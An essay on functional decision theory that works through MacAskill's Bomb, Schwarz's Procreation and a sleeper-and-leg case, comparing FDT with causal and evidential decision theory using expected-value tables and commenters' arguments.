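This repair works because almost any cost is enough. If taking Right costs c, taking Left is the better policy whenever c is greater than V × 10⁻²⁴. At V = $1,000,000, c only has to exceed a billionth of a billionth of a dollar, so placing the Right box one step further away would do. Heighn can therefore easily find a suitable cost, but MacAskill could use the same tiny cost to make his case more extreme, since the agent would burn to death for following a policy that usually saves it one step.

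If c is exactly zero, FDT recommends Right. FDT's verdict therefore depends on a preference that MacAskill has to give the agent, and the one he chose is odd given his stipulation that nobody else exists.

The same reader noticed that the agent can trust the predictor only so far, because however good she is, it may have misunderstood what it knows about her. Suppose it thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that she is a fraud who is wrong half the time. A policy of taking Left then carries a 1 in 2,000 risk of burning, an expected loss of $500 at V = $1,000,000, so taking Right is better. If the agent puts the chance of fraud at only 1 in 1,000,000, the expected loss falls to 50 cents and taking Left is better.

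A real person who meant to take Left, and then saw a bomb there, would surely conclude that someone had misinformed her about the predictor. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* makes the same point and adds that she should wonder whether she had gone mad. The post sets these doubts aside because a thought experiment can stipulate what the agent believes. Without that stipulation, FDT's answer would depend on whether the agent may revise its opinion of the predictor's record because of the bomb, which FDT does not specify.

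### What the simulation sees

The threshold calculation assumed that the simulated agent sees a bomb, which MacAskill doesn't specify. Wei Dai pointed out this gap in a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Whether FDT ever leads the agent to burn depends on what one assumes the simulated agent sees.

Suppose the simulated agent sees an empty Left box. It takes Left, since Left is free and harmless, and the predictor leaves the real box empty. If a real agent sees a bomb, the predictor must have made an error, which happens once in a trillion trillion predictions. The agent's reaction to the bomb has no bearing on her forecast, because the simulation contained no bomb. The agent should therefore take Right, and FDT and UDT agree with CDT and EDT.

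Now suppose that the simulated agent sees a bomb in Left and reads the note. The forecast then depends on how the agent responds to a bomb, and an agent that would take Left almost never finds one. This is the version in which FDT recommends Left and the unlucky agent burns. (Dai adds that an agent in this version can't tell whether it is itself the simulation, which matters if it cares only about itself.)

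With V at $1,000,000, the four possible policies have the following expected losses:

| If Left holds a bomb | If Left is empty | Simulation sees an empty box | Simulation sees a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| take Right | take Left | $10⁻²² | about $100 |
| take Left | take Left | $10⁻¹⁸ | $10⁻¹⁸ |
| take Right | take Right | $100 | $100 |
| take Left | take Right | about $1,000,000 | about $100 |

If the simulation sees an empty box, the best policy is to take Left unless there is a bomb in it, which is what most people would choose without any theory. If the simulation sees a bomb, that policy costs about $100, and the best policy is to always take Left.

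A third possibility is that the predictor looks for any forecast that will come true. If an agent takes Left unless it contains a bomb, either forecast will: she can predict Right and put a bomb in Left, and the agent will take Right, or she can predict Left and leave the box empty, and the agent will take Left. Her accuracy doesn't determine which forecast she picks. If she picks the bomb with probability m, the agent's policy has an expected loss of about $100 × m. Taking Left in every case still has an expected loss of about $10⁻¹⁸, so it is the better policy if m is greater than 10⁻²⁰, and even a slight suspicion that the predictor is malicious would put m above that.

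The note complicates Bomb. Heighn returned to the problem in *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), and a comment on that post works out how notes change the set of possible decision functions. If there is no note and the agent can't see into the boxes, every agent has the same information, so there are only two possible functions, one that chooses Left and one that chooses Right. With notes, an agent may find no note, a note that predicts Left, or a note that predicts Right. It has two options in each situation, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible functions.

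One of these functions takes Left when there is no note and otherwise does the opposite of what the note predicts. Whenever the predictor leaves a truthful note for an agent who follows it, her forecast is wrong. If she leaves notes with probability p and a note is truthful with probability t, she gets this agent wrong at least p × t of the time. But MacAskill stipulates that she is wrong only once in 10²⁴ times, so p × t can be at most 10⁻²⁴, which means she can almost never leave truthful notes.

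If the predictor's notes are usually truthful, they must be about as rare as her mistakes. The commenter calculates that the best function in that case takes Left when there is no note and Right when a note predicts Right. When a note predicts Left, the agent should take Left only if the chance that the note is false is below $100/V, or 1 in 10,000 at V = $1,000,000. An agent with this function who reads MacAskill's note takes Right and lives. The commenter concludes that MacAskill analysed a problem without notes and applied the answer to a problem with a note.

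Another reader objected that this is a fact about the scenario and not about FDT, since any scenario in which the predictor announces its forecasts will fail if the agent sets out to contradict them. That seems fair. Counting the functions shows that MacAskill's wording doesn't settle what FDT recommends, but someone could word the case more carefully.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* repairs the original case, citing a comment by Stuart Armstrong on the confusion in it. In the new version, called Bomb*, both boxes are transparent and there is no note. The predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left, with an error rate of one in a trillion trillion. An agent can no longer make the forecast wrong by acting against it, since anyone who would take Left on seeing a bomb will almost certainly find Left empty. FDT clearly recommends Left here.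 MacAskill's objection therefore still applies, and the rest of the argument concerns this version.

### A bet that the agent has lost

Defenders of FDT admit that the unlucky agent burns but deny that it chose badly. Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, compares the objection to a gambler calling a bet irrational after losing it, even though the odds were a trillion trillion to one in his favour. The commenter who proposed the coin toss compares it to calling people fools for boarding a plane that later crashed.

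If 10²⁴ agents with a policy of taking Left faced Bomb, about one would burn, a loss Heighn values at $1,000,000, and the others would pay nothing. The same number of agents with a policy of taking Right would lose close to $10²⁶ in total. Heighn concludes that Bomb is an argument for FDT.

Demski thinks the two sides disagree about what belongs to a decision problem. Under CDT and EDT, Bomb is the same problem as a choice between burning and paying $100 with no predictor. Under FDT, the two problems are entirely different, because the predictor makes burning extremely improbable for an agent that takes Left, and FDT weights it accordingly. Demski also proposes that anyone who invents such a case should be able to describe a procedure that puts agents into it, and should judge the agents by how they do over the whole procedure. An experimenter would have to put about 10²⁴ agents with a policy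 of taking Left through the procedure to get one of them in front of a bomb.

Game theorists draw a similar distinction. A strategy can be the best one for a game as a whole and still include a bad move at a point the game will almost never reach. Theorists can accept this, or they can require a strategy to be the best from every point onwards, however improbable. Demski says that FDT's recommendation in Bomb is the best strategy for the whole game, while CDT's comes from adding this requirement.

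Other defenders say that the situation is too improbable to matter. A comment on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* calls the case unfair because it arises in roughly 0% of futures. This is a weaker defence than the comparison with a bet. The situation is rare only for agents that would take Left, since those that would take Right see a bomb nearly every time. FDT also prescribes a choice for the rare occasion, so critics can fairly ask whether that choice is a good one.

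Heighn replies differently, arguing that the agent doesn't face a fixed forecast. According to *The omnizoid Heighn FDT Debate 1*, the decision happens twice, once in the agent's head and once in the predictor's simulation. *Defending Functional Decision Theory* concludes that one can't describe a nearly perfect predictor and then ask the agent to reason as if the forecast and the choice were independent. In the 2025 post, Heighn goes further and argues that the agent lacks "full knowledge" that it will burn, because it may itself be the simulation.

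### Nothing left to find out

Critics answer that the bet is over. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a blogger who thinks CDT is probably correct, restates the case in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* as asking whether to set oneself on fire for no benefit. The agent isn't uncertain about anything. It knows there is a bomb in Left, and the bomb is real however rare the situation is.

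Defenders have told Bentham's Bulldog that "for no benefit" is unfair, since agents with this policy do better overall. He replies that the phrase is accurate at the moment of choice, because nothing good will come of taking Left. The agent may well be better off being the kind that takes Left, but Bentham's Bulldog holds that decision theory is about which acts are rational, and that which dispositions to have or how to program a machine are separate questions.

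If the boxes stayed closed until the agent had chosen, taking Left would be an excellent gamble. Left would almost certainly be empty, with a one in a trillion trillion chance of holding a bomb, and nobody would blame an agent that lost. In Bomb, however, the boxes are open, and the agent in front of the bomb can still take the other box. A gambler who has already lost has no further choice to make, and neither does the passenger on the falling plane. A closer parallel would be a passenger who has a parachute beside her and refuses to use it because it costs $100.

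The defender can complete that parallel. To match Bomb, the planes would have to crash almost every time for passengers who would pay for the parachute, and almost never for those who wouldn't. Someone who knew this before boarding, and put an ordinary dollar value on her life, would want to be a passenger who refuses to pay. The parallel then has every feature of Bomb, and people still disagree about what she should do when the plane is falling.

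A commitment made in advance would settle what the agent does. In the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, one reader observed that even a completely selfish agent would want to commit to Left before opening her eyes. Another replied that the agent in the story never made that commitment, so she can agree that it would have been good and still take Right. FDT's defenders need a further premise here, as they did in the case of the traveller.

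*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests that loyalty to one's earlier self could make sense of keeping a commitment one never made. The agent it describes resolved long ago to act on any commitment that would have been good to make. Faced with the bomb, the agent works out whether its earlier self would have chosen a few hours of cleaning or a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of burning to death. It then weeps, nearly grabs the safe box, and takes the bomb because it could not live with betraying that earlier self. The post treats whether a human could do this as an empirical question.

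If no agent could knowingly take the box with the bomb, the consequences would be mild. A good predictor would foresee that the agent would lose its nerve, and would put the bomb in Left. The agent would then take Right, lose $100 or an afternoon, and survive. Only an agent that really would take the bomb gets the usual benefit of the policy and runs the risk.

### Bomb as a ransom demand

MacAskill gives his predictor no reason for putting bombs in boxes. If she has one, Bomb becomes similar to a ransomware attack. An extortionist can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to restore it. If the company refuses, it loses the data, but the extortionist has wasted the effort of the attack and may attract the police. The extortionist therefore forecasts the company's response beforehand, attacking if the company would pay and leaving it alone if it would refuse.

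Encrypting the data corresponds to putting the bomb in Left, paying the ransom to taking Right, and refusing to pay after an attack to taking the bomb. The story adds only the extortionist's costs. It also explains the note and shows what the predictor has to simulate, since an extortionist needs to know how the company would respond to a demand.

A company that follows CDT pays the $100. A company that follows FDT refuses, so extortionists almost never attack it. Once in a trillion trillion times, an extortionist misjudges the company and it loses its data. Seen this way, the agent burns because it follows a policy against extortion, on the one occasion when that policy fails. With a more ordinary extortionist, who misjudges 1% of companies, refusing is still the better policy for any company that values its data at less than $9,900.

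The comparison makes FDT's verdict look less strange, but some of its appeal comes from features that Bomb lacks. Real companies that refuse to pay can expect to discourage later attacks, on themselves and on others. MacAskill's predictor is dead, and his agent will never meet anyone again. A company that refuses a ransom also merely lets the loss happen, whereas the agent in Bomb has to reach for the box that will kill it. Someone can support a firm policy against paying ransoms for the sake of the future and still think that the last victim of the last extortionist should pay. (Ordinary blackmail, where the victim faces ruin instead of fire, raises the same question with a living opponent.)

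The size of the stakes may also distort people's judgement. When one outcome is a horrible death and the other is a $100 fee, fear pushes readers towards the safe option before they have thought about the structure of the problem. A commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* illustrates this with a button that pays $100 but carries a one in a trillion trillion chance that the person who presses it will burn to death. The commenter expects that most people wouldn't touch it, although the case involves no predictor and has nothing to do with FDT. The commenter suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less accurate.

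With a 1% error rate, the policy of taking Left then has an expected loss of $10, and the policy of taking Right an expected loss of $99. An FDT agent that sees the fine in Left still takes Left, and loses $1,000 when it could have paid $100. This is much easier to accept than burning to death, and it resembles the traveller's payment in the city. But it still violates Guaranteed Payoffs, since the agent can see both losses and chooses the larger one.

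## Choosing a miserable life in order to have been born

In Bomb, the agent burns to death for a policy that usually saves it $100. In Schwarz's case Procreation, a man's sacrifice protects his having been born, which he values far more than $100.

### The father's decision

The man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that children would make his life miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. He values existing very highly, even if miserably.

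FDT recommends having children. The man first supposes that his decision function returns "no children". His father probably used the same function to make the same choice, so in that case his father probably had no children and the man was never born. The man then supposes that the function returns "children". In that case his father probably had a child, and the man exists and is miserable. He prefers a miserable life to never having existed, so he has children.

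CDT recommends having no children. The father made his decision decades ago, and the man exists whatever he does now, so having children would only make him miserable. EDT gives the same recommendation. If the man has children, that is some evidence that his father followed FDT, but he already knows that he was born, so this evidence can't make him more confident of it. UDT recommends having children, as FDT does, provided that the man's own existence counts as one of the observations he must not assume when choosing his policy.

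The father and son are like the two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Nobody in this story predicts anything, and the father did not care what his son would do.

Schwarz uses the case to show that FDT's recommendations depend on more than the effects of the agent's own character. The traveller gained from being a man who would pay, because the driver responded to that fact about him, but the son gains nothing from being a man who would have children, because his father never responded to any fact about him. An engineer who could choose the son's decision theory at birth should choose CDT, because the son has already been born and will be happy with CDT.

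The argument from advance commitment doesn't help FDT here either. The traveller and the agent in Bomb could at least have bound themselves before anyone forecast their choices, but the son can't bind himself before his father decides, because he doesn't exist yet. A defender of FDT has to imagine him choosing a policy from a point of view he never had.

Schwarz asks why FDT doesn't use a more modest supposition, namely only that the agent is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act in this situation. In the desert, this would still favour paying, since the driver responds to what kind of agent the traveller is. In Procreation, it would favour staying childless, because supposing something about the son alone doesn't change his father's decision. FDT recommends having children only because the son supposes a different output for everyone who uses the theory, including his father.

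### What the two lives are worth

Schwarz gives no numbers. In *Defending Functional Decision Theory*, Heighn values a life without children at $1,000,000 and a life with children at $100,000, and assumes a 99% chance that father and son decide alike. His calculation assigns a value of zero to never having existed.

| The son's decision | Father decided the same way (99%) | Father decided the other way (1%) | Expected value |
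|---|---|---|---|
| Have children | exists miserably, $100,000 | never exists, $0 | $99,000 |
| Have none | never exists, $0 | exists happily, $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

FDT therefore recommends having children by a margin of $89,000. A CDT agent takes his existence for granted, compares $100,000 with $1,000,000, and has no children. Heighn says the CDT agent ends up with $990,000 more than the FDT agent, but Heighn's figures give a difference of $901,000, or $900,000 if both men exist.

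To see how far the verdict depends on these figures, let m be the value of the miserable life, g the value of the good one, and q the probability that father and son decide alike. With never existing at zero, having children is better under FDT when:

qm > (1 − q)g, which means m > g × (1 − q)/q

If q is 0.99 and g is $1,000,000, FDT recommends having children only when the miserable life is worth more than about $10,101. FDT can therefore recommend that a man give up almost 99% of the value of his life. If m stays at $100,000, FDT recommends having children only when q is above about 0.909.

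This is the same calculation the traveller makes when a life is worth $1,000,000 and the ride costs $900,000, except that a father replaces the driver and never having existed replaces death.

Schwarz says only that the man has reason to believe his father followed FDT, and that there is a "significant probability" he wouldn't exist if FDT recommended against children, which is looser than a 99% match. Suppose the man thinks it 50% likely that his father followed FDT when facing the same choice, and that a father who didn't follow it would have had a child half the time. His chance of existing is then 75% if FDT recommends children and 25% if it doesn't. At Heighn's values, having children is worth 0.75 × $100,000 = $75,000 and having none is worth 0.25 × $1,000,000 = $250,000, so an FDT agent stays childless. He would have children only if he were more than about 82% sure that his father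 followed FDT, or if he valued the miserable life at more than a third of the good one.

Schwarz adds that the man's existence slightly confirms that his father followed FDT, since he knows that his father decided to have a child. If FDT recommends having children, the probability that his father followed it rises from the example's 50% to two thirds. But it is unclear whether an FDT agent may use this evidence. To use it, he has to take it as given that his father had a child, and then his own existence no longer depends on what FDT recommends. FDT has no rule that lets him learn about his father from his birth while treating the birth as still open.

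### How much the man wants to exist

In the desert, adding the same sum to every outcome changed nothing. The value of never existing is different, because the man can rate it higher or lower without changing what he thinks of either life. Call it N. With Heighn's other figures, having children is better when:

$99,000 + 0.01N > $10,000 + 0.99N, which means N < about $90,816

A man who values never existing at $95,000 and a miserable life at $100,000 prefers the miserable life. But under FDT, he should stay childless, because the $5,000 advantage of existing miserably doesn't outweigh losing a 1% chance of happiness.

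Schwarz's man values existing apart from any pleasure or pain in his life. We can represent this by adding a fixed sum E to the value of any life he might have and assigning zero to never existing. Suppose that, apart from E, his good life is worth $1,000,000 and his miserable life is worth −$50,000. Having children is then better when 0.99 × (E − $50,000) is greater than 0.01 × (E + $1,000,000), which is true for any E above about $60,714. As E grows, the quality of his life matters less to the decision. If he values existing at a billion dollars, FDT recommends having children even if his father is only slightly more likely than not to have decided as he does.

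Now suppose that the man would rather never have existed than be miserable. If the miserable life is worth −$100,000, the expected value is −$99,000 with children and $10,000 without. FDT recommends staying childless however closely father and son agree, because having children would make him more likely to exist, but only in a life he doesn't want.

A man might also care how his life goes without caring whether he exists. No single value of N can represent this, because if never existing were worth the same to him as a happy life and also the same as a miserable one, he would have to value the two lives equally, and he doesn't. It is better to leave out the outcomes in which he doesn't exist and compare the ones that remain. He then chooses a happy life without children over a miserable life with them, as he would under CDT.

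| What the man wants | Miserable life | Good life | FDT value of children | FDT value of none | FDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heighn's figures | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $99,000 | $10,000 | children |
| Barely prefers misery to never existing | $5,000 | $1,000,000 | $4,950 | $10,000 | none |
| Values existing in itself at $150,000 | $100,000 | $1,150,000 | $99,000 | $11,500 | children |
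| Would rather not exist than be miserable | −$100,000 | $1,000,000 | −$99,000 | $10,000 | none |
| Doesn't care whether he exists | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | none |

CDT and EDT recommend having no children in every row, since they never ask what he thinks of not existing.

The word "miserable" makes FDT's verdict sound worse than it has to be. Schwarz's man has to be miserable and still very glad to exist. Such people are perhaps not rare, but they are less unfortunate than the word suggests. If his life were so bad that he wished he had never been born, as readers may imagine, FDT would recommend avoiding it.

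The example also requires the man to care only about himself. If his child follows FDT and faces the same choice, the child will have a miserable life too. If the man cared about his child's life, he would have a reason for or against having children that has nothing to do with his father.

### Whether never existing can have a value

A traveller who dies in the desert loses the rest of his life, whereas nobody would have lost anything if the man's father had stayed childless. It is therefore less obvious that one can compare the value of never having existed with that of a happy or a miserable life.

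Philosophers disagree about whether existing can be better for a person than never existing. John Broome argues that it can't. He reasons that if living were better for a woman than never having lived, then never having lived would have been worse for her. But if she had never lived, there would have been nobody for it to be worse for.

Hilary Greaves and John Cusbert reply that this argument proves too much, in a chapter of the Institute for Futures Studies' *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (2021). Suppose that Connie doesn't exist, but would have had a better life in one possible world than in another. Both sides of the debate agree that the first world is better for her. Someone who denies this because Connie doesn't exist, and who also thinks that such comparisons are true in every possible world or in none, has to conclude that no possible world is ever better than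 another for anyone who might not have existed, which Greaves and Cusbert consider absurd.

Greaves and Cusbert suggest that when people call one world better for someone than another, they are comparing two ways things could have gone for that person. For anybody, one of those ways is never to have been born, which they call a "null life". Their account leaves open whether a null life is better or worse than any other life, or can't be ranked at all. They think this is a question about value, which metaphysics can't settle, and the two of them lean towards different answers.

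Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *The Value of Existence*, hold that one thing can be better for a person than another only if that person exists. This view fits the man in Procreation well. He exists, so his life can be better for him than never having been born. It doesn't follow that his father's staying childless would have been worse for him. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also see no need to assign zero welfare to people who never exist. *Glad to be alive* (2023) likewise defends comparing existence with nonexistence for people who actually exist.

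Krister Bykvist disagrees, arguing in *The benefits of coming into existence* that nothing has any value for a person who doesn't exist, "not even neutral value". If he is right, two $0 entries in Heighn's table should be blank. Greaves and Cusbert discuss a similar argument that a person can't have any level of well-being, even zero, in a world where he doesn't exist. They object that this argument assumes what it is meant to prove, because its opponents may hold that having no well-being can be true of a person who doesn't exist, just as not being rich can.

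This debate is about what is good for a person, whereas the utilities in decision theory represent what an agent wants. The man may want to have existed even if existing is no better for him, perhaps because he is proud of his work and wants somebody to have done it. *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence* (2020) treats it as plausible that what is good for a person and what is preferred are partly linked, since whatever anyone has most reason to prefer for a person's sake would be better for that person. But wanting one's work to exist is a different kind of preference, and FDT can use it whichever side of the debate is right.

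The usual way to measure how much someone wants something is to offer him gambles. Heighn's figures imply that the man would be indifferent between a miserable life for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of the happy life and a 90% chance of never having existed. But nobody can offer him that gamble, because he already exists. Under CDT and EDT, none of his choices depend on how he would answer, so he doesn't need an opinion. An FDT agent in Procreation needs a fairly precise answer before he can decide whether to have children.

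The philosophical debate matters most for a self-regarding agent, who cares only about what is good or bad for himself. If Bykvist is right, such an agent can't assign a value to the outcomes in which he doesn't exist, so FDT's formula can't produce a total. The obvious repair is to leave those outcomes out, and then FDT recommends having no children. If Greaves and Cusbert are right that a null life may be worse than a miserable one, the agent can assign the missing values and may choose misery. Schwarz avoids the problem by stipulating that the man in his example highly values existing, but FDT's verdict then depends on that stipulation.

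### Whether the father had the same reason

A commenter on Schwarz's post objected in 2022 that the story is impossible. The son has a reason to have children because his existence depends on what FDT recommends. His father's existence didn't depend on his own choice in the same way, so an FDT father would have stayed childless to avoid the misery. Since he had a child, his choice must have differed in some way from his son's. We then can't infer anything about the father's decision from the son's.

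Schwarz answers that he wrote only that the man has reason to believe his father faced the same choice. A belief can be reasonable but false, and CDT and EDT can both handle an agent who holds such a belief. Schwarz adds that he would reconsider if someone showed him a proper application of FDT to the case.

This answer is enough, provided that the father also believed his own existence depended on a parent who followed FDT. FDT applies a function to everything the agent takes into account. If the father considered only how miserable children would make him, his input to the function differed from his son's, and their outputs needn't match. The father's belief could have been mistaken. Suppose a family hands down an undated letter that reads, "Your father followed FDT and faced the same choice you face now." The first reader's father may not have followed FDT, but a reader who trusts the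 letter will follow FDT, have children and pass the letter on, so it will be true from the next generation onwards.

Because FDT's central supposition is still undefined, neither Schwarz nor the commenter can derive a verdict from the theory alone. Schwarz's reading follows FDT's treatment of the calculators and the predictor. It is the natural reading, but it depends on counting father and son as facing the same decision problem.

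### The line of ancestors

In 2019, another commenter asked why the father accepted a miserable life. If he reasoned like his son, he did it because the grandfather would otherwise have stayed childless. The grandfather did it for the same reason, and so on back through the family. But there must have been a first ancestor who had no such reason and didn't want to be miserable. He would have stayed childless, and none of his descendants would exist. The commenter concluded that no FDT agent could face this problem.

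That follows if every ancestor was certain to decide as the man does. Schwarz replied that he meant a non-deterministic case, in which the father only probably followed FDT. One ancestor who followed a different theory or had a child by accident is enough to start the line, as is a first reader who trusts the letter by mistake.

When the links are only probable, the regress strengthens FDT's recommendation. Suppose the man treats his grandfather's decision as open too, and that his father and grandfather each independently had a 99% chance of deciding as FDT recommends. If FDT recommends having children, both did so with probability 0.99 × 0.99, and the miserable life has an expected value of $98,010. If FDT recommends having none, both must have gone against it for him to exist, with probability 0.01 × 0.01, and the happy life has an expected value of only $100. FDT now recommends having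 children if the miserable life is worth more than about $102. Including the great-grandfather lowers this threshold to about $1.03.

A man who values a miserable life at $5,000 should therefore stay childless if he considers only his father's decision, but have children if he also considers his grandfather's. FDT doesn't specify how many generations back he should go. This is again the problem of separating background facts from observations, and here the way he separates them determines whether he should have children.

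Everyone alive has an unbroken line of ancestors who had children, so one might worry that FDT tells all its followers to have children too. An older post, *You're in Newcomb's Box*, raises this possibility for anyone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem. It begins with a god called Prometheus, who looks through blueprints for possible human embryos and creates the ones that please him. It then replaces Prometheus with natural selection. On this view, a person exists because he is going to have lots of children, in the same sense that box B contains a million because he isn't going to take box A.

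Natural selection is a weaker comparison than Schwarz's father, who follows FDT and so reasons as his child does about whether to have children. Natural selection favours genes that made earlier people have children, and it involves no model of what anyone will decide. Those people mostly became parents through desire, habit or accident. A childless person's decision might be evidence about his genes, but FDT ignores that kind of correlation. Unless someone's ancestors reasoned as he does about the same question, FDT gives him no reason to have children for the sake of having been born.

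### One problem or two

Schwarz concludes that FDT agents have a much worse life than CDT agents in Procreation. Heighn accepts this but attributes it to how the case is set up. A CDT son's father follows a different theory, so the father's decision doesn't depend on the son's, and the son can stay childless at no risk. An FDT son can't separate his decision from his father's. Heighn says the two sons face different problems, with different probabilities, and that the FDT son makes the best choice open to him. A commenter on Schwarz's post made the same objection in January 2022, and Schwarz didn't reply there.

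omnizoid, in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, replies that the FDT son could do better by following CDT. (omnizoid is the name under which Bentham's Bulldog debated Heighn.) Heighn had already answered that the son is choosing whether to have children, and that following CDT isn't one of his options. omnizoid grants that this is the choice, but points out that the sons who take his advice are happy and the ones who take Heighn's are miserable.

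Both of them are describing the same father. If FDT recommends having children, he probably has a son, whichever theory that son grows up to follow. A CDT son and an FDT son are therefore equally likely to be born, and the CDT son is $900,000 better off. The probabilities in Heighn's table differ from the CDT son's only because the FDT son supposes that FDT had recommended something else. A defender can fairly say that the FDT son can't avoid this, since he and his father use the same function and it can't return different answers for them. That explains why an FDT agent ends up miserable, but a CDT agent in the same position is still happy.

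The commenter who raised the regress had claimed that FDT does better when the father's decision is only probable, because following FDT makes the agent more likely to exist. Schwarz answered that he couldn't see any meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in Procreation. He is right if the two sons being compared have the same father, because giving the son FDT then doesn't make him more likely to be born.

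Heighn offers a mirror image in which the father follows CDT. He says that an FDT son will then stay childless and be happy, while a CDT son will also stay childless and almost certainly not exist. But a CDT father who expects children to make him miserable will stay childless whatever theory his son would have followed. Either son is born only if something goes wrong with the father's decision, and either is happy if he is. Heighn gets a difference by taking the FDT son's birth for granted and not the CDT son's. This shows how much depends on whose birth one holds fixed, but it doesn't show that CDT does worse. (What would make a comparison fair is a question that arises for all of these cases.)

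### Procreation* and the man who already exists

To remove the imbalance, Heighn revises the case as Procreation*. The only change is that the father followed the son's "very decision procedure", so an FDT son had an FDT father and a CDT son had a CDT father. Heighn concludes that FDT beats CDT, because FDT agents have children and live miserably, while CDT agents have none and almost certainly don't exist.

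This version does resemble the desert. With Heighn's figures, 990 of every 1,000 possible FDT sons are born, all miserable, compared with only 10 of every 1,000 possible CDT sons, all happy. The total for the FDT sons is much higher, at $99 million compared with $10 million for the CDT sons.

But the average FDT son who exists has a life worth $100,000, while the average CDT son who exists has one worth $1,000,000. FDT does better only if one also counts as losses the 990 CDT sons who were never born. In the desert case, by contrast, the 990 people who would have refused to pay do exist, and they die when the driver leaves them behind. If Bykvist is right that nothing has any value for people who never exist, nobody in Procreation* is worse off for following CDT.

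Heighn's wording also favours his side. In Procreation*, the man is told as a premise that if he were not to have children, he probably wouldn't exist. A causalist would reject that premise, because the man already exists and would still exist if he decided against children. Schwarz makes the same complaint about Newcomb's problem, where the natural view is that someone who took an empty box would get an empty box. The causalist can accept that father and son use the same procedure without accepting Heighn's description of what would follow.

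A reader of *Defending Functional Decision Theory* put the objection to Heighn more briefly: "you already exist". Heighn agreed that he does. If he exists, he replied, then his father had a child, and since he decides exactly as his father did, he will have children too and can't be a follower of CDT. He explained that his decision procedure runs first in his father and runs again in him only if it returned "children" the first time. Heighn added that if one insists on assuming that he exists, there is hardly a decision left to make.

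That reply requires father and son always to make the same decision. In Heighn's own figures they differ 1% of the time, so a man can exist, decide against children, and be happy, as 10 CDT sons in every 1,000 do. Their existence doesn't determine what they will decide, so whether to have children is an ordinary choice with a $900,000 difference between the options. A perfect match would remove these men, but it would also bring back the 2019 commenter's problem of the first ancestor, who had no reason to start the family.

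The man also can't doubt that he exists, whereas an agent facing a predictor sometimes can. A commenter on omnizoid's post thinks the whole dispute may depend on this point, because an agent who might be a simulation inside a predictor's head doesn't yet know whether anyone will create the real version. In Procreation, nobody simulated the son. His decision procedure had run before only in his father, a real man with a life of his own. Even if the son can't tell which of the two he is, that uncertainty gives a self-regarding man no reason to have children, since the father got only misery for himself by bringing his son into existence.

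The reader who told Heighn that he already exists thought one could still defend having children, but only if one cares how many branches of reality contain oneself, which the reader considered arguably just a matter of preference. A man with that preference can gain from a father's decision in another branch, but the man Schwarz describes wants to exist, and he already does.

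## Cutting off a leg to have been woken, and who gains from it

FDT's verdict in Procreation depends on how a man compares his life with never having been born. A case by Bentham's Bulldog doesn't require that comparison, because the man in it was already alive when a predictor forecast his choice, and he stood to lose the rest of his life.

### Thirty years after waking

Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor simulates one of the sleepers to forecast whether, thirty years after waking, he will painfully cut off his leg for no benefit. She wakes him if she predicts that he will, and otherwise leaves him asleep. Her forecasts are 99.9% accurate, and waking is very good for him. He woke thirty years ago. Should he now cut off his leg?

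CDT and EDT recommend keeping the leg. He is awake whatever he does now, so cutting it off can neither cause him to have woken nor give him new evidence that he did. FDT recommends cutting it off, because if he supposes that his decision function returns "keep", he must suppose that it also returned "keep" in the simulation, in which case he would probably still be asleep. UDT also recommends cutting it off, because that was the better policy before he knew whether he would wake.

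Let W be the value to him of waking up, and L his loss from cutting off the leg, including the pain. Staying asleep has value zero.

| Policy | Predictor right (99.9%) | Predictor wrong (0.1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut | wakes and loses the leg, W − L | stays asleep, 0 | 0.999 × (W − L) |
| Keep | stays asleep, 0 | wakes and keeps the leg, W | 0.001 × W |

Cutting is the better policy when:

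0.999 × (W − L) > 0.001 × W, which means L < (0.998 / 0.999) × W, or about 0.999W.

If waking is worth $1,000,000 and the leg $300,000, a policy of cutting is worth $699,300 and a policy of keeping is worth $1,000. FDT would recommend cutting off any leg worth less than about $999,000 to him. For a $300,000 leg, cutting is the better policy if the predictor is right more than about 59% of the time.

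The formula is the same as for the traveller in the desert, with waking in place of rescue and the leg in place of the $1,000. But unlike the traveller, the sleeper made no promise, and cutting off the leg benefits nobody in the way that the $1,000 benefits the driver. If paying the driver seems right only because it is honest or grateful, cutting off the leg should seem wrong.

Because of the thirty-year delay, FDT can also recommend larger sacrifices. W covers his whole waking life, including the years he has already enjoyed. Suppose those thirty years were worth $900,000 and the rest of his life is worth $100,000. If the predictor had woken only people who would kill themselves after thirty years, L would be $100,000, and FDT would recommend that he die. With a predictor this accurate, FDT would recommend this whenever the first thirty years made up more than about 0.1% of the value of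 his waking life.

Assigning a value to staying asleep is less controversial than assigning one to never having existed. A man who never wakes loses his future, much as a man who dies does. Bykvist's objection that nothing has value for people who never exist therefore doesn't apply to him.

Bentham's Bulldog argues that the sleeper has no reason to make himself more likely to wake, because the probability that he is awake is already 100%. One reader of the post answered that cutting off the leg is the correct choice, though he wasn't sure he would have the courage. Of every 1,000 people who would cut, 999 wake up, compared with one of every 1,000 who would not, but that one keeps both legs.

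### Whether he might be the simulation

Some defenders of FDT say that the man can't be sure he is the real sleeper. The predictor ran a simulation of him, and it might seem to him just like his life. If he is the simulation, cutting off his leg causes the predictor to wake the real man. The sacrifice would then have an ordinary causal benefit, and even a CDT agent might make it.

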